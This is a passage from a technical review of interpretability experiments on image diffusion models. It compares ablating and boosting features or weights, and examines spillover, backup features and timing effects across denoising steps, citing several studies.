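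The results on a later model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, are mixed. Zeroing negative weights raised the share of recognisable parachutes from 63.2% to 96.4%, but the share of recognisable cassette players rose only from 15.6% to 18.6%, which could be chance. Zeroing positive weights reduced the share of recognisable churches from 90.6% to 38.0%.

### Two rankings

The two procedures rank the weights by different measures, so the positive and negative weights are not two ends of one list. The erasing score is based on how much the prompt changes the prediction on generated images, while the strengthening score is based on the error on real photographs.

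One weight could therefore score high on the erasing measure and strongly negative on the strengthening measure. Suppose a weight makes the words "chain saw" strongly affect the image, but pulls it towards a chain saw unlike those in the five photographs. Both procedures would zero this weight, the erasing one to remove chain saws and the strengthening one to improve them. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how much the two sets of weights overlap. Ranking the weights once, by a single *J*, and ablating each end of the ranking would demonstrate opposed roles more clearly.

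### Does a negative weight hold the concept back?

A component can have a negative score even if the model has no specific mechanism for suppressing chain saws. Nguyen and colleagues describe negative components as suppressing knowledge, which suggests that such a mechanism exists.

In a classifier, removing part of the model can strengthen one label just by weakening a competing one. Shah and colleagues ablated three of a classifier's 22,720 filters, which changed its label for an image of a ballpoint pen from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". Those filters had counted against "ballpoint pen", but perhaps only by supporting "keyboard". In an image generator, weights that help draw radios could count against cassette players in the same way.

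Training also makes some negative scores likely. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the gradient of the error over the whole training set tends to zero as training finishes. A weight's score over all the data should then be close to zero, so a weight that makes images of chain saws worse should make other images better. The small losses in other classes are consistent with weights being compromises between many kinds of image.

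An earlier experiment gives a stronger reason for doubt. In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) made Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw one particular subject, such as a specific cat or wooden pot, by zeroing weights in its attention layers. They selected weights whose reduction would lower the model's error on a few photographs of the subject, while penalising changes to how it draws other members of the same category. On average, they zeroed 1.32% of the attention weights per subject. The results looked much like those from retraining the same weights at full precision.

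Apart from the details of the error measure, this is the same sign test that CAD uses to find negative weights. Liu and colleagues also add up the score at several values as the weight shrinks, which partly protects against the straight-line mistake described above. Their work qualifies Nguyen and colleagues' claim that earlier research on where models store knowledge had missed negative components.

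But Stable Diffusion had presumably never learned to draw that particular cat, so the zeroed weights can't have been suppressing it. Zeroing them fitted the model to the photographs, much as a short round of training would. Since CAD also strengthens objects by reducing the error on a handful of photographs, some of its gains may come from the same kind of fitting. Repeating the procedure with five different photographs of chain saws could test this. If the model has weights that suppress chain saws in general, the procedure should select largely the same weights for both sets of photographs.

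### Doubling weights instead of zeroing them

In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues try to erase the ten objects by multiplying negative weights instead of zeroing positive ones. If the scores are right, enlarging a weight that suppresses a concept should also weaken that concept.

| Intervention | Target recognised | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Positive weights set to zero | 1.6% | 70.4% |
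| Negative weights × 1.5 | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Negative weights × 2 | 3.5% | 70.6% |
| Negative weights × 3 | 0.2% | 35.8% |

Doubling the negative weights removes about as much of the target as zeroing the positive ones, and harms other objects about as much. Tripling them ruins much else. Liu and colleagues had avoided scaling weights up for a related reason, which was that a weight can shrink only to zero but can grow without limit.

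By the straight-line estimate, multiplying by 1.5 should change *J* half as much as doubling does, yet recognition of the target didn't fall at all. A threshold between 1.5 and 2 could explain this, but the individual results suggest a simpler explanation. In the model edited against golf balls, for example, recognition of the other nine objects averaged 76.31%. The average was the same when each of those nine objects was tested in the model edited against it, and the two averages match to two decimals for all ten edits. Such a match is extremely unlikely unless all ten edited models produced the same images. The multiplication by 1.5 therefore probably never took effect, perhaps because the program rounded 1.5 down to 1. If so, the effect of a modest increase is still unknown.

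A full paired test would zero and double each set of weights, using one *J* throughout:

| Weights | Set to zero (β = −1) | Doubled (β = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive score | less of the object: confirmed | more of the object: not tested |
| Negative score | more of the object: confirmed for five classes | less of the object: confirmed for ten classes |

The lower row comes closest to testing weights in both directions. However, Nguyen and colleagues don't specify which *J* they used to choose the weights they doubled, so the two entries may describe different weights.

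The same reasoning applies to features. The slope *g* that predicts the effect of scaling a feature is also an existing amount multiplied by a gradient, and it can be negative, as it is for a shadow feature's effect on brightness. An experimenter who ablates a feature should measure increases as well as decreases, because the feature may have been suppressing a property.

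## When do removal and boosting disagree, and what does each disagreement mean?

Removal here means ablating or reversing a feature, and boosting means amplifying or injecting it. Each can have the expected effect or fail to, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Removal | Boosting | Likely meaning | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | the feature contributes to the property and can also bring it about | the pushes were far outside the normal range |
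| works | fails | the feature needs others, or the property is already at its maximum | the removal damaged the image |
| fails | works | other features can replace it, or it contributes little to this image | the boost was far outside the normal range |
| fails | fails | the feature detects something without influencing it | wrong denoising step, wrong position or wrong measurement |

### Two small circuits

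The two mixed outcomes are easiest to understand in a circuit with only two features. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses such circuits to explain patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. If copying in activations from a run without some behaviour breaks that behaviour, the original activations were *necessary* for it. If copying activations from a run with the behaviour restores it in a run that lacked it, the copied activations were *sufficient*. This is a general argument about networks, illustrated with language models, and not a result about image generators.

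Ablation is a rough test of necessity, and injection is a rough test of sufficiency. Suppose features A and B influence whether an animal has stripes. In an OR circuit, either feature is enough to produce stripes, while in an AND circuit both are required.

| Circuit | Remove A when both are active | Add A when neither is active |
|---|---|---|
| OR | stripes stay, because B is enough | stripes appear |
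| AND | stripes disappear | nothing happens, because B is missing |

The result depends on the starting image as well as the circuit. Removing A also has an effect in the OR circuit if B is inactive, and adding A also has an effect in the AND circuit if B is already active. The same feature can therefore give different results for two prompts.

Strong interventions can hide the difference between the OR and AND circuits. Suppose each active feature contributes 2, and stripes appear when the total reaches 1 in the OR circuit or 3 in the AND circuit. In the OR circuit with both features active, ablating A leaves a total of 2, so the stripes stay. Reversing A to −2 brings the total to 0 and removes the stripes, which wrongly suggests that they depended on A. In the AND circuit, injecting A without B produces no stripes at a strength of 2 but does at a strength of 4. Surkov and colleagues removed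 features by reversing them, as did Mazur and colleagues, so their successful removals are weaker evidence of necessity than true ablations would be.

### When both work: moving features between two images

If a feature passes both the removal and boosting tests at ordinary strengths, the model used it to produce the property in one image, and boosting it can produce the property in another. Other features may still be able to produce the same property.

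The most systematic test of SDXL Turbo's features combines adding and removing in one edit. This is RIEBench, the editing benchmark that Surkov and colleagues built. Each example has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a cute little bunny with big eyes and a cute little pig with big eyes. SDXL Turbo generates both images from the same random start, and a segmentation model outlines the two animals. The program then averages each feature's coefficient inside each outline and computes

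score = feature's share of all activity in the pig − its share in the bunny

If a feature accounts for 5% of the activity in the pig and 1% in the bunny, it scores 0.04. The program runs the bunny prompt again, adds the highest-scoring features and subtracts the lowest-scoring ones. The result is an animal with traits of both.

The nine types of edit are changing an object (36 examples), adding one (27), deleting one (43), and changing the content (21), pose (20), colour (30), material (26), background (46) or style (47). Surkov and colleagues started with 50 examples of each type and kept those where both images showed the intended content and the segmentation model outlined it correctly. The results therefore apply to prompts the image model already handles well.

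They measured the edited image's LPIPS distance from the original and its CLIP similarity to the prompt for the desired image. A good edit increases CLIP similarity a lot while adding little LPIPS distance. Together, the measures help explain failures. If an edit is too weak, neither value changes much, while a destructive edit increases the distance without bringing the image closer to the new prompt.

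Surkov and colleagues compared the features with two alternatives. One moved individual neurons (each block has 51,200). The other, dense steering, added the block's whole update from inside the pig's outline and subtracted the update from inside the bunny's. For a given LPIPS distance, the features reached higher CLIP similarity than both alternatives in every type of edit except deleting an object. Dense steering was still highly effective, and the feature edits came to resemble it as the researchers moved more features. Features therefore seem to have an advantage mainly in smaller, more selective edits.

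To delete an object, the program compares the features inside the object's outline with those in the rest of the image. It then subtracts the object's features inside the outline and adds the background's. The object often reappeared somewhere else. A likely reason is that the original prompt still mentions the object, while the subtraction covers only its old position. CLIP similarity is also a poor measure of deletion, because an image with a dog in it can still match a prompt that doesn't mention one.

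RIEBench can't show whether an edit's effect came from the features it added or the ones it subtracted, because all nine procedures do both. Running each example once with only the additions and once with only the subtractions would show how often each of the four outcomes occurs.

### When only removal works

A boost can fail because the feature lacks the context it needs. Surkov and colleagues suspect that features in up.0.0, the "detail" block, need suitable features in earlier and later blocks. These features produced abstract images that were hard to relate to their labels when switched on under an empty prompt. The paired prompts in RIEBench supply such a context, which may explain why object edits mostly used features from this block. Context also mattered for the GAN units that could draw a door in a wall but not in the sky.

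Something else in the image may also block the boost. Boosting blue did not visibly change FLUX.1's red apple, and reversing red mostly turned it green. When Mazur and colleagues did both, three of five random starts gave a blue apple. A blue apple therefore seems to need both changes, though five images is a very small sample.

Their experiment with dogs and cats is larger, and it includes a test of the cat-suppressing feature by itself:

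| Intervention on dog prompts | Images with a cat |
|---|---|
| Reverse the dog features (α = −60) | 1 of 36 |
| Reverse the cat-suppressing feature (α = −60) | 0 of 36 |
| Reverse both (α = −20 and −30) | 13 of 36 |

Anyone who tested the cat-suppressing feature alone would have concluded that it does nothing. Mazur and colleagues point out that the joint test also used different strengths, so it doesn't isolate this feature's contribution. Changing the dog features less strongly might by itself make the model more able to draw a cat.

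Saturation is a simpler reason for a boost to fail. A photograph of a tiger already covered in stripes can't gain many more. The measurement can also saturate, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn about probabilities. Suppose a classifier's internal score for "tiger" is 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98.2%. Raising the score by 2 increases the probability by 1.6 percentage points, while lowering it by 2 reduces the probability by 10 points. An experimenter who looked only at probabilities would conclude that removal works and boosting hardly does, although both changed the score by the same amount. If the score started at −4, the experimenter would conclude the opposite. Reporting the score avoids this problem.

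Removal can also appear to work because it damages the image. Mazur and colleagues reversed two features for reflections, one in layer 11 of FLUX.1 and one in layer 12. The reflection disappeared or clearly weakened in 44 images for the layer-11 feature and 48 for the layer-12 feature. The water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of those 44 images, but in only 18 of the 48. If the researchers had counted only the lost or weakened reflections, the two features would have looked about equally good.

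### When only boosting works

Removal fails in an OR circuit because something else supplies the property. The best evidence of this in an image generator is FLUX.1's red feature, because many objects stayed red when Mazur and colleagues reversed it alone. They then reversed three more features along with it and compared four ways of choosing the three, over eight prompts and 30 random starts:

| Features reversed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
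|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Plus the three most specific to the prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Plus the three most often active alongside it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three that feed into it | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The last two rows suggest that several features were keeping the objects red. The difference in how often they produced the requested colour (82.1% against 76.7%) could be chance. The last method destroyed fewer objects, and nearly all of those came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry. That prompt failed from all 30 random starts, perhaps because removing a strawberry's associations with red leaves too little to make it recognizable.

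Mazur and colleagues say that words such as "stop sign" keep raising the red feature's activity after its reversal. That can't be the whole explanation, because they multiplied the activity by −80, so a stronger input to the feature should make the reversal stronger. It seems more likely that some of the red reaches the image through other features.

Redundancy also appears among attention heads. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) studied prompts for which one concept crowds out another in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Ablating one, two or three heads mostly left the problem unchanged, even when the ablation covered only the early denoising steps, so many heads seem to contribute to it.

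### Backups and counterweights

A second feature may be active all along, or it may become active only after the first is removed, in which case language-model researchers call it a backup. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of what an ablation removed. A backup usually makes the original component look less important without hiding its effect completely.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation comes from components that already oppose the main signal in the untouched model, and isn't a response to damage. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried 53–57% of the effect on the answer. They then moved these neurons in steps from their normal values to their values for the opposite statement. Of 81 later components that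 the change could reach, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. Ahmad and colleagues call these *counterweights*. Weakening the main signal also weakens their opposition to it, which looks like repair.

Comparing removal with boosting could help distinguish backups from counterweights. In an invented example, a feature contributes 10 to some property. A backup supplies 7 when the feature is missing, while a counterweight always subtracts 60% of whatever the feature contributes.

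| | Untouched | Feature removed | Feature doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a backup | 10 | 7 (−3) | 20 (+10) |
| With a counterweight | 4 | 0 (−4) | 8 (+4) |

The backup makes removal look much weaker than boosting. The counterweight makes both look weaker by the same amount, so it can't explain a disagreement between them. This assumes that counterweights also grow in proportion to a boost, which is an extrapolation. Ahmad and colleagues only weakened and inverted the main neurons, and the responses levelled off beyond full inversion. No one in these studies looked for counterweights in an image generator.

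### Does a later denoising step undo the change?

In a model with several denoising steps, each step could also compensate for an intervention's effect on the previous step. Recent experiments are consistent with this, but most of their results have a simpler explanation.

In *AttentionBender*, Cole and Grierson (2026) generated 4,560 videos with Wan 2.1, a small video diffusion transformer, while shifting, scaling, rotating, flipping, blurring, sharpening or amplifying its cross-attention maps. The effects were often weak or out of proportion to the change. Distorting the map for one word left many videos close to the original, while distorting the maps for all words changed them much more. Changes in the first three of ten steps more often altered the layout, while changes in the last three were often barely visible. At extreme strengths, the videos collapsed into abstract fields of colour.

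Cole and Grierson suggest that the model is redundant and has a "self-healing" tendency. Their single-word results fit redundancy, because other parts of the network may carry the same information. But they changed attention maps rather than features, and attention maps determine where information from the prompt goes. They also judged the videos by eye and describe their findings as observations about one model.

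An intervention late in generation can have a weak effect without any healing, because the image may already contain the property. Mazur and colleagues reversed the text features for "cat" in FLUX.1 during either the first two or the last two of four steps. The early reversal removed the cat in 72.2% of the images, while the late reversal removed it in none of 36. The text stream's share of the influence on the image features they traced fell from 89.9% in the first step to 5.4% in the last. By then, the cat was already in the partly denoised image and no longer depended on the word.

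Changing the prompt partway through generation leads to the same conclusion. In *SPARE* (2026), switching from "green apple" to "red apple" after the first few steps no longer changed the apple's colour in Stable Diffusion. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) uses such switches to find the step at which a concept becomes fixed.

To test whether the model compensates for a removal, an experimenter could ablate a feature in only one early step and record its coefficient in later steps. If the coefficient recovers, or related features become more active than in a run without the ablation, the model is compensating. If neither happens and the image still looks the same, the feature was probably redundant or unimportant. SDXL Turbo is useful for this test because it can generate an image in one step, in which case only later layers can compensate.

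Boosting can also reveal an influence that is too weak to determine what the image shows. When FLUX.1 drew a flying animal for "a bat", baseball features were active too. The picture had no baseball in it for removal to take away, but Mazur and colleagues produced baseball scenes by boosting those features. Because the boosts were large, they are weak evidence of how much the features affect the image at their normal strength.

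### When neither works

Neither removing nor boosting three of the nine up.0.0 features in the sloth image had the expected effect. These features may detect something that other parts of the model control, like the language-model features that activate reliably on a word but have little effect on the generated text. Choosing features by what activates them can therefore turn up features that don't control the image as expected.

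As a remedy, Arad and colleagues tried discarding features with low output scores, meaning those that hardly made their associated words more likely when boosted. This roughly doubled how often the steered text contained the intended words, while discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. But the output score is itself a boosting test, so it identifies features that work when boosted, which may not be the ones necessary for the model's output.

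Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared 90 sparse autoencoders for language models. They found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between how interpretable an autoencoder's features were and how well they steered. In a random pair of these autoencoders, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time. When they kept only the features with the largest effect on the model's predictions, the correlation fell to about zero. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), also on language models, adding top-ranked features beyond a certain number either didn't improve steering or made it worse.

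An intervention can have an effect that the chosen measure doesn't detect. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, suppressed the token that received the most attention at each denoising step of Stable Diffusion 3. Over 553 prompts, the images matched their prompts as well as before, so an experimenter who measured only CLIP similarity would have recorded no effect. But the images changed about six times as much as when the researchers masked the same number of random tokens. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, likewise found that changes at some heavily attended positions had little effect on the scores of two diffusion transformers, so heavy attention isn't a reliable sign of influence.

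### Can a small push predict an ablation?

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested two ways to predict the effect of an intervention, using four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and simple addition. The first used a *probe*, a regression that estimates the model's output from a feature's activity. The second used the gradient, much like the slope *g* used earlier for scaling a feature.

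For small steering steps, the gradient predicted the effect almost exactly, while the probe typically overestimated it more than a hundredfold. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe's result looks worse than guessing partly because it often predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. It did so because it read only the last position of the prompt, where many of the features were never active.

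In one example, which the researchers chose afterwards as an illustration, a model gave "Turkish" a 34.9% probability as the language spoken in Turkey. Ablating the feature that a standard discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer.

The gradient is reliable only over a limited range. When Guo and colleagues pushed a feature by as much as its highest observed activity, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in nearly all cases. At five times that distance, the actual effect per unit differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. A modulation factor of +6 would push a feature already near its maximum even further than that. These results come from language models, but they are a good reason to test image features at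 several strengths.

Ablation and injection can disagree on average even when every response is linear. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 10 in one image, where each unit brightens the picture by 1. In another image its coefficient is 0, and each unit would darken the picture by 3. Ablation darkens the first image by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, for an average change of −5. Injecting one unit into both changes their brightness by +1 and −3, for an average of −1. Both interventions darken the images on average, so the feature appears to brighten images when tested by ablation and to darken them when tested by injection.

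This happens because ablation acts only where the feature is active, while injection acts everywhere the experimenter chooses. In the language models, the part of the predicted ablation effect that came from this link between a feature's activity and its effect was often larger than the rest. Doubling the feature instead of injecting it solves the problem in the example. The first image becomes brighter by 10 and the second stays the same, so the average change is +5, the exact opposite of the change from ablation.

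## What happens to the rest of the image when a feature is changed in one place or everywhere?

The features of up.0.1, SDXL Turbo's "style" block, have very different effects depending on where an experimenter adds them. In *Unpacking SDXL Turbo* (2024), the first version of *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues turned these features on at every position under an empty prompt and got images that looked like textures. When they scaled the same features during an ordinary generation, the change stayed close to the positions where each feature was active, and most of the rest of the image looked the same.

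For a later version of the paper, Surkov and colleagues brushed over part of an image by hand and added one up.0.1 feature there, then did the same in another part with a different feature. Each edit changed the texture under the brush and left most of the picture unchanged, even after several edits in a row. This result comes from a single image made as an illustration. The researchers also added up.0.1 features at every position for unrelated prompts, but judged this a poor way to use a block that usually acts locally.

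The textures and the brushed edits differ in more than the size of the region, because the empty-prompt test also removes the prompt and the block's other features, leaving little else to shape the picture. A fairer comparison would add the feature everywhere under an ordinary prompt, at the same strength as in the brushed edits.

Changing a feature everywhere can mean either scaling it or injecting it across the whole image. If the feature is active at 20 of the 256 positions, scaling changes only those 20, while injecting changes all 256. Scaling a feature across the whole image can therefore change fewer positions than injecting it into one corner.

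### How a local change spreads

Changing a feature in one place can still affect the rest of the image, because later layers combine information from different positions. A convolution typically computes each new value from a position and its eight neighbours, so a change spreads by one position per convolution. One position on SDXL Turbo's 16 by 16 grid corresponds to 32 pixels of the finished image.

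Self-attention can carry a change across the whole image in one layer. It works like the cross-attention described earlier, except that each position takes a weighted average over the positions in the image instead of over the prompt. If a position divides its attention equally among all 256 positions, it receives 1/256 of a change made at one position and a quarter of a change made at 64, even if those are on the far side of the picture. Real attention is much less even, and the change can itself affect how much attention the altered positions receive.

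Some of the U-Net's layers also rescale activations by their spread over the whole image. If a strong local push raises that spread from 1 to 1.25, every activation the experimenter left alone shrinks by a fifth. In a model with several denoising steps, these effects recur at each step, because the next step starts from an image that the push has already altered.

Attention to nearby positions would help keep a change local, and SDXL Turbo seems to have the positional information to do this. The grids that Surkov and colleagues studied contain no explicit coordinates, but simple classifiers trained on the input to each of the four blocks identified a position's row and column with 95.6–99.4% accuracy. This doesn't show that attention uses the information.

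Spillover outside the edited region is sometimes correct. If an experimenter adds a lamp to one corner of a room, the opposite wall should get brighter. Edits to lighting features, such as the ones that seemed to have opposite effects in the sloth image, could look wrong if they changed nothing outside the edited region.

### Spillover in the four blocks

Surkov and colleagues measured how far changes spread in SDXL Turbo. They took images that activated each feature strongly, scaled the feature with β at −10, −5, 5 and 10, and compared the results with the originals pixel by pixel. They calculated the distance between two pixels as the sum of the differences in red, green and blue, up to a maximum of 765.

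A pixel counted as inside the active area if the feature was more active in that pixel's patch than in half of the image's patches, and as outside if the feature's activation in that patch was zero. Scaling the feature adds nothing where its activation is zero, so any change outside is spillover from patches where the feature was active.

| Block and area | β = −10 | β = −5 | β = +5 | β = +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
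| down.2.1, inside | 148.2 | 124.2 | 101.4 | 128.9 |
| down.2.1, outside | 116.0 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 105.6 |
| mid.0, inside | 69.2 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 59.9 |
| mid.0, outside | 32.2 | 18.5 | 15.2 | 29.8 |
| up.0.0, inside | 105.3 | 77.7 | 63.6 | 88.6 |
| up.0.0, outside | 38.4 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 37.1 |
| up.0.1, inside | 125.0 | 73.1 | 68.6 | 98.9 |
| up.0.1, outside | 26.8 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 34.7 |

The paper is inconsistent about which value in each pair, such as 125.0 and 26.8 for up.0.1 at β = −10, is for inside the active area and which is for outside. The later version's caption and the first version's text both give the order as outside, then inside. But both versions also say that up.0.0 and up.0.1 features affect the active area more than its surroundings. The first value is larger in all 16 pairs, so that statement can be true only if the first value is the one for inside. The table above uses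 this order, which also agrees with the brushed edits. With the opposite order, a feature in up.0.1 would change the places where it is inactive almost five times as much as the places where it is active.

Spillover is smaller relative to the change inside the edited area in later blocks. At β = −10, the change outside is 78% of the change inside for down.2.1, 47% for mid.0, 36% for up.0.0 and 21% for up.0.1. The network runs the blocks in this order, and the ranking is the same at the other three strengths. We would expect this pattern if spillover comes from the layers after the edited block, since fewer layers follow up.0.1. But differences in what the blocks do may also contribute. A feature that changes the composition has to affect more than its own patch, because moving a person to the left uncovers whatever was behind them.

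Doubling the push from −5 to −10 increases the change inside by 71% in up.0.1 but by only 19% in down.2.1. The weaker push has probably already replaced much of the scene in down.2.1, and this measure can't rise much further once that has happened.

Pushing a feature down changes the active area more than pushing it up by the same amount, in all four blocks and at both strengths, possibly because later layers respond less predictably to negative coefficients, which never occur in ordinary generation. Outside the active area, the same is true in every block except up.0.1, where pushing up causes more change than pushing down (34.7 against 26.8 at a strength of 10, and 21.9 against 16.4 at a strength of 5). Surkov and colleagues don't explain this exception. Boosting colour or light might affect the surroundings in a way that removing colour doesn't, but the averages aren't enough to confirm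 this.

These distances have no sign, so they also can't show whether the two pushes have opposite effects. None of the four strengths is an ablation.

The boundary between inside and outside is also rough. For a feature active on less than half of the image, every active patch counts as inside, however weak the activation. A patch just beyond the edge counts as outside, although a single convolution could spread the change that far. Some of the measured spillover may therefore be change right next to the active area rather than in distant parts of the image. Reporting the change by distance from the active area would separate the two.

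### Early edits move objects, middle edits change style

In a model with many denoising steps, what an intervention can change also depends on when it happens. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by intervening in the early, middle or final stage of generation. They trained a separate autoencoder for each stage and changed features in the U-Net's bottleneck, where the grid has only 8 by 8 positions.

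The local intervention was meant to place an object, such as a bee, a book or a dog, in one quarter of the image. The program added the object's features in that quarter and subtracted one unit of each feature everywhere else. The subtraction was intended to set the features to zero there, but the published formula does so only where the coefficient was 1. A coefficient of 3 would fall to 2, and a coefficient of 0 would become −1. The edit therefore also alters features outside the chosen quarter, and the change there isn't an ablation.

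For the global intervention, Tinaz and colleagues added a single feature at every position to change the image's style. They tried cartoon, sea-and-sand and painted looks on 1,000 prompts. They counted an edit as a success if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the target concept by any amount.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edits that succeeded | Average rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS after the style edit |
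|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

(The paper's text swaps the early and final success rates for style, but the values for the individual concepts support the order given here.)

By chance, the object would land in the right quarter 25% of the time, so the local edit clearly worked only in the early stage. Things that Tinaz and colleagues hadn't targeted, such as a flower, stayed in the picture. In the middle stage, the same kind of edit distorted the image without moving the object. In one picture, a push towards "book" in the top left turned a tea cup there into a book, while the large book that filled most of the scene stayed where it was. The edit could still change what was in a region when it was too late to rearrange the scene. In the final stage, only small details changed.

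The global edit, by contrast, rearranged the picture in the early stage without giving it the intended style at any strength. In the middle stage it changed the style and kept the layout, and in the final stage it made only minor changes to texture. The success rates of 69% and 78% are weaker evidence than they seem, because a change unrelated to the target would raise the similarity about half the time.

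Tinaz and colleagues also found direct evidence that the model settles the layout early. They used the features active in the first denoising step to predict where the objects named in the prompt would end up. The predicted and actual regions had an average IoU of about 0.26, which for two regions of equal size means that they share about 41% of their area. The predictions improved until the middle of the process and then levelled off. This agrees with the result from FLUX.1, where reversing the "cat" features removed the cat only if it was done in the early steps.

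Timing may not explain all of the differences. The strength setting for the local edits was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final stage. The early edits may have succeeded partly because they were stronger, although the three settings belong to different autoencoders and aren't strictly comparable. For the style edits, Tinaz and colleagues chose features by hand for the middle stage, but for the other two stages they took the features whose labels were closest in meaning. A poor match could also explain why an early edit failed to produce the style.

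They suggest that the early edits needed so much strength because some information bypasses them. A U-Net's skip connections carry activations around the bottleneck, from the down-sampling path to the up-sampling path. Guidance also uses the prediction made without the prompt, which bypasses the edit too. Information from the original image can therefore leak into the edited region, just as the edit can leak out of it.

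### A thousand edits with a mask

*D-Scope* measured how much an edit confined to one object achieves and how much it affects the rest of the picture. The researchers wrote 1,000 test cases by putting each of 100 target descriptions, such as a red dress or curly hair, in ten prompts. Half of the prompts don't specify the attribute, and the other half specify a different one, such as a green dress. For each case, the program picks one feature by comparing the description with the image patches that activate each feature most. It then adds that feature only inside the target object's outline.

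The strength is relative to the typical length of the model's activations, so a strength of 0.15 adds a vector 15% of that length. The researchers tried ten strengths from 0.05 to 1.5. They measured the gain in the target region with SigLIP 2, a model that, like CLIP, compares images with text. They measured changes in the rest of the picture with LPIPS, excluding a 12-pixel margin around the target so that a slightly blurred edge wouldn't count as spillover.

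They compared the single feature with two alternatives that use more information. The first changed the prompt and kept the same random start. The second added a dense direction at the same positions as the feature. This direction is the difference between the average activations in the target region under the original and the changed prompt.

| Method | SANA-Sprint (gain / change outside) | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
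|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, average over 15 autoencoders | 0.031 / 0.160 | 0.020 / 0.052 | 0.028 / 0.239 |
| Dense direction | 0.039 / 0.147 | 0.029 / 0.060 | 0.035 / 0.219 |
| Changed prompt | 0.038 / 0.393 | 0.036 / 0.290 | 0.039 / 0.421 |

Measured by LPIPS distance, editing one feature changed the surroundings 18% to 57% as much as changing the prompt did, but it also produced a smaller gain. In two of the three models, the dense direction produced a larger gain than the single feature and changed the surroundings slightly less. The mask therefore seems to matter more for keeping an edit local than using a single sparse feature does.

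These results depend on how the researchers chose the strength. For each case, they kept whichever of the ten strengths gave the largest gain, then measured the change outside on that same image. Suppose one strength gives a gain of 0.0300 with an outside change of 0.10, and a greater strength gives 0.0301 with 0.20. Under this rule, they would keep the second image, although almost everyone would prefer the first. In an actual example with a red dress, doubling the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the dress without increasing the gain.

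Picking the best of ten also inflates the gain, since even a useless direction would raise the score at some strength in many cases. The feature, the strength and the final score all came from the same SigLIP 2 model, so an edit that this model in particular scores highly has an advantage at every stage. Choosing the strengths on one set of cases and testing them on another, alongside random directions, would give a more realistic estimate of the gain.

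Comparing SANA with SANA-Sprint gives some evidence that spillover builds up over denoising steps. SANA-Sprint is a faster model distilled from SANA, and the researchers used SANA-Sprint's autoencoders and features in both. SANA takes more steps and receives the push at each one, and the change outside the target region was 49% larger in SANA for both the single feature and the dense direction. Changing the prompt had only a 7% larger effect outside that region in SANA, so it is less likely that SANA's images are simply easier to change. But the two models differ in more than the number of steps, and a push in only one step of SANA would be a cleaner test.

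A feature that fits the description better may still change more of the rest of the image. A second way of choosing features subtracts a plain description such as "dress" from "red dress" to focus the search on the colour. This increased the average gain for all 15 autoencoders in each of the three models. The change outside the target area fell for 14 of the 15 autoencoders in Nitro-1-PixArt and 8 of the 15 in SANA-Sprint, but rose for all 15 in SANA. The researchers suggest that the program chooses a feature by what activates it, whereas spillover depends on how the feature's decoder direction affects later layers.

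Colours and patterns were fairly easy to change, but an object's state or shape was harder. The mask may be part of the reason. To open a closed umbrella, the model has to draw well beyond the positions the closed one covers, where the intervention isn't applied. If it does, the measure counts the new part of the umbrella as unwanted change.

### Suppressing a style wherever it appears

Style covers the whole picture, so changing it should preserve the subject rather than the surroundings. In another experiment, *D-Scope* tries to suppress ten styles, including mosaic, watercolour and Van Gogh, by changing one feature per style. It uses no mask and intervenes wherever the feature's coefficient is above its average over the ten styles.

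The program changes the coefficient using Cywiński and Deja's rule, with a multiplier of −1. This reverses the feature, so the results don't show the effect of setting the coefficient to zero.

For each generator, the researchers chose the autoencoder that suppressed the most, provided that a classifier still recognised at least 90% of the other styles and of the objects.

| | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt |
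|---|---|---|
| Target style no longer recognised | 53.8% | 44.0% |
| The same, after changing another style's feature | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Other styles still recognised | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Object still recognised in plain images | 92.5% | 97.0% |

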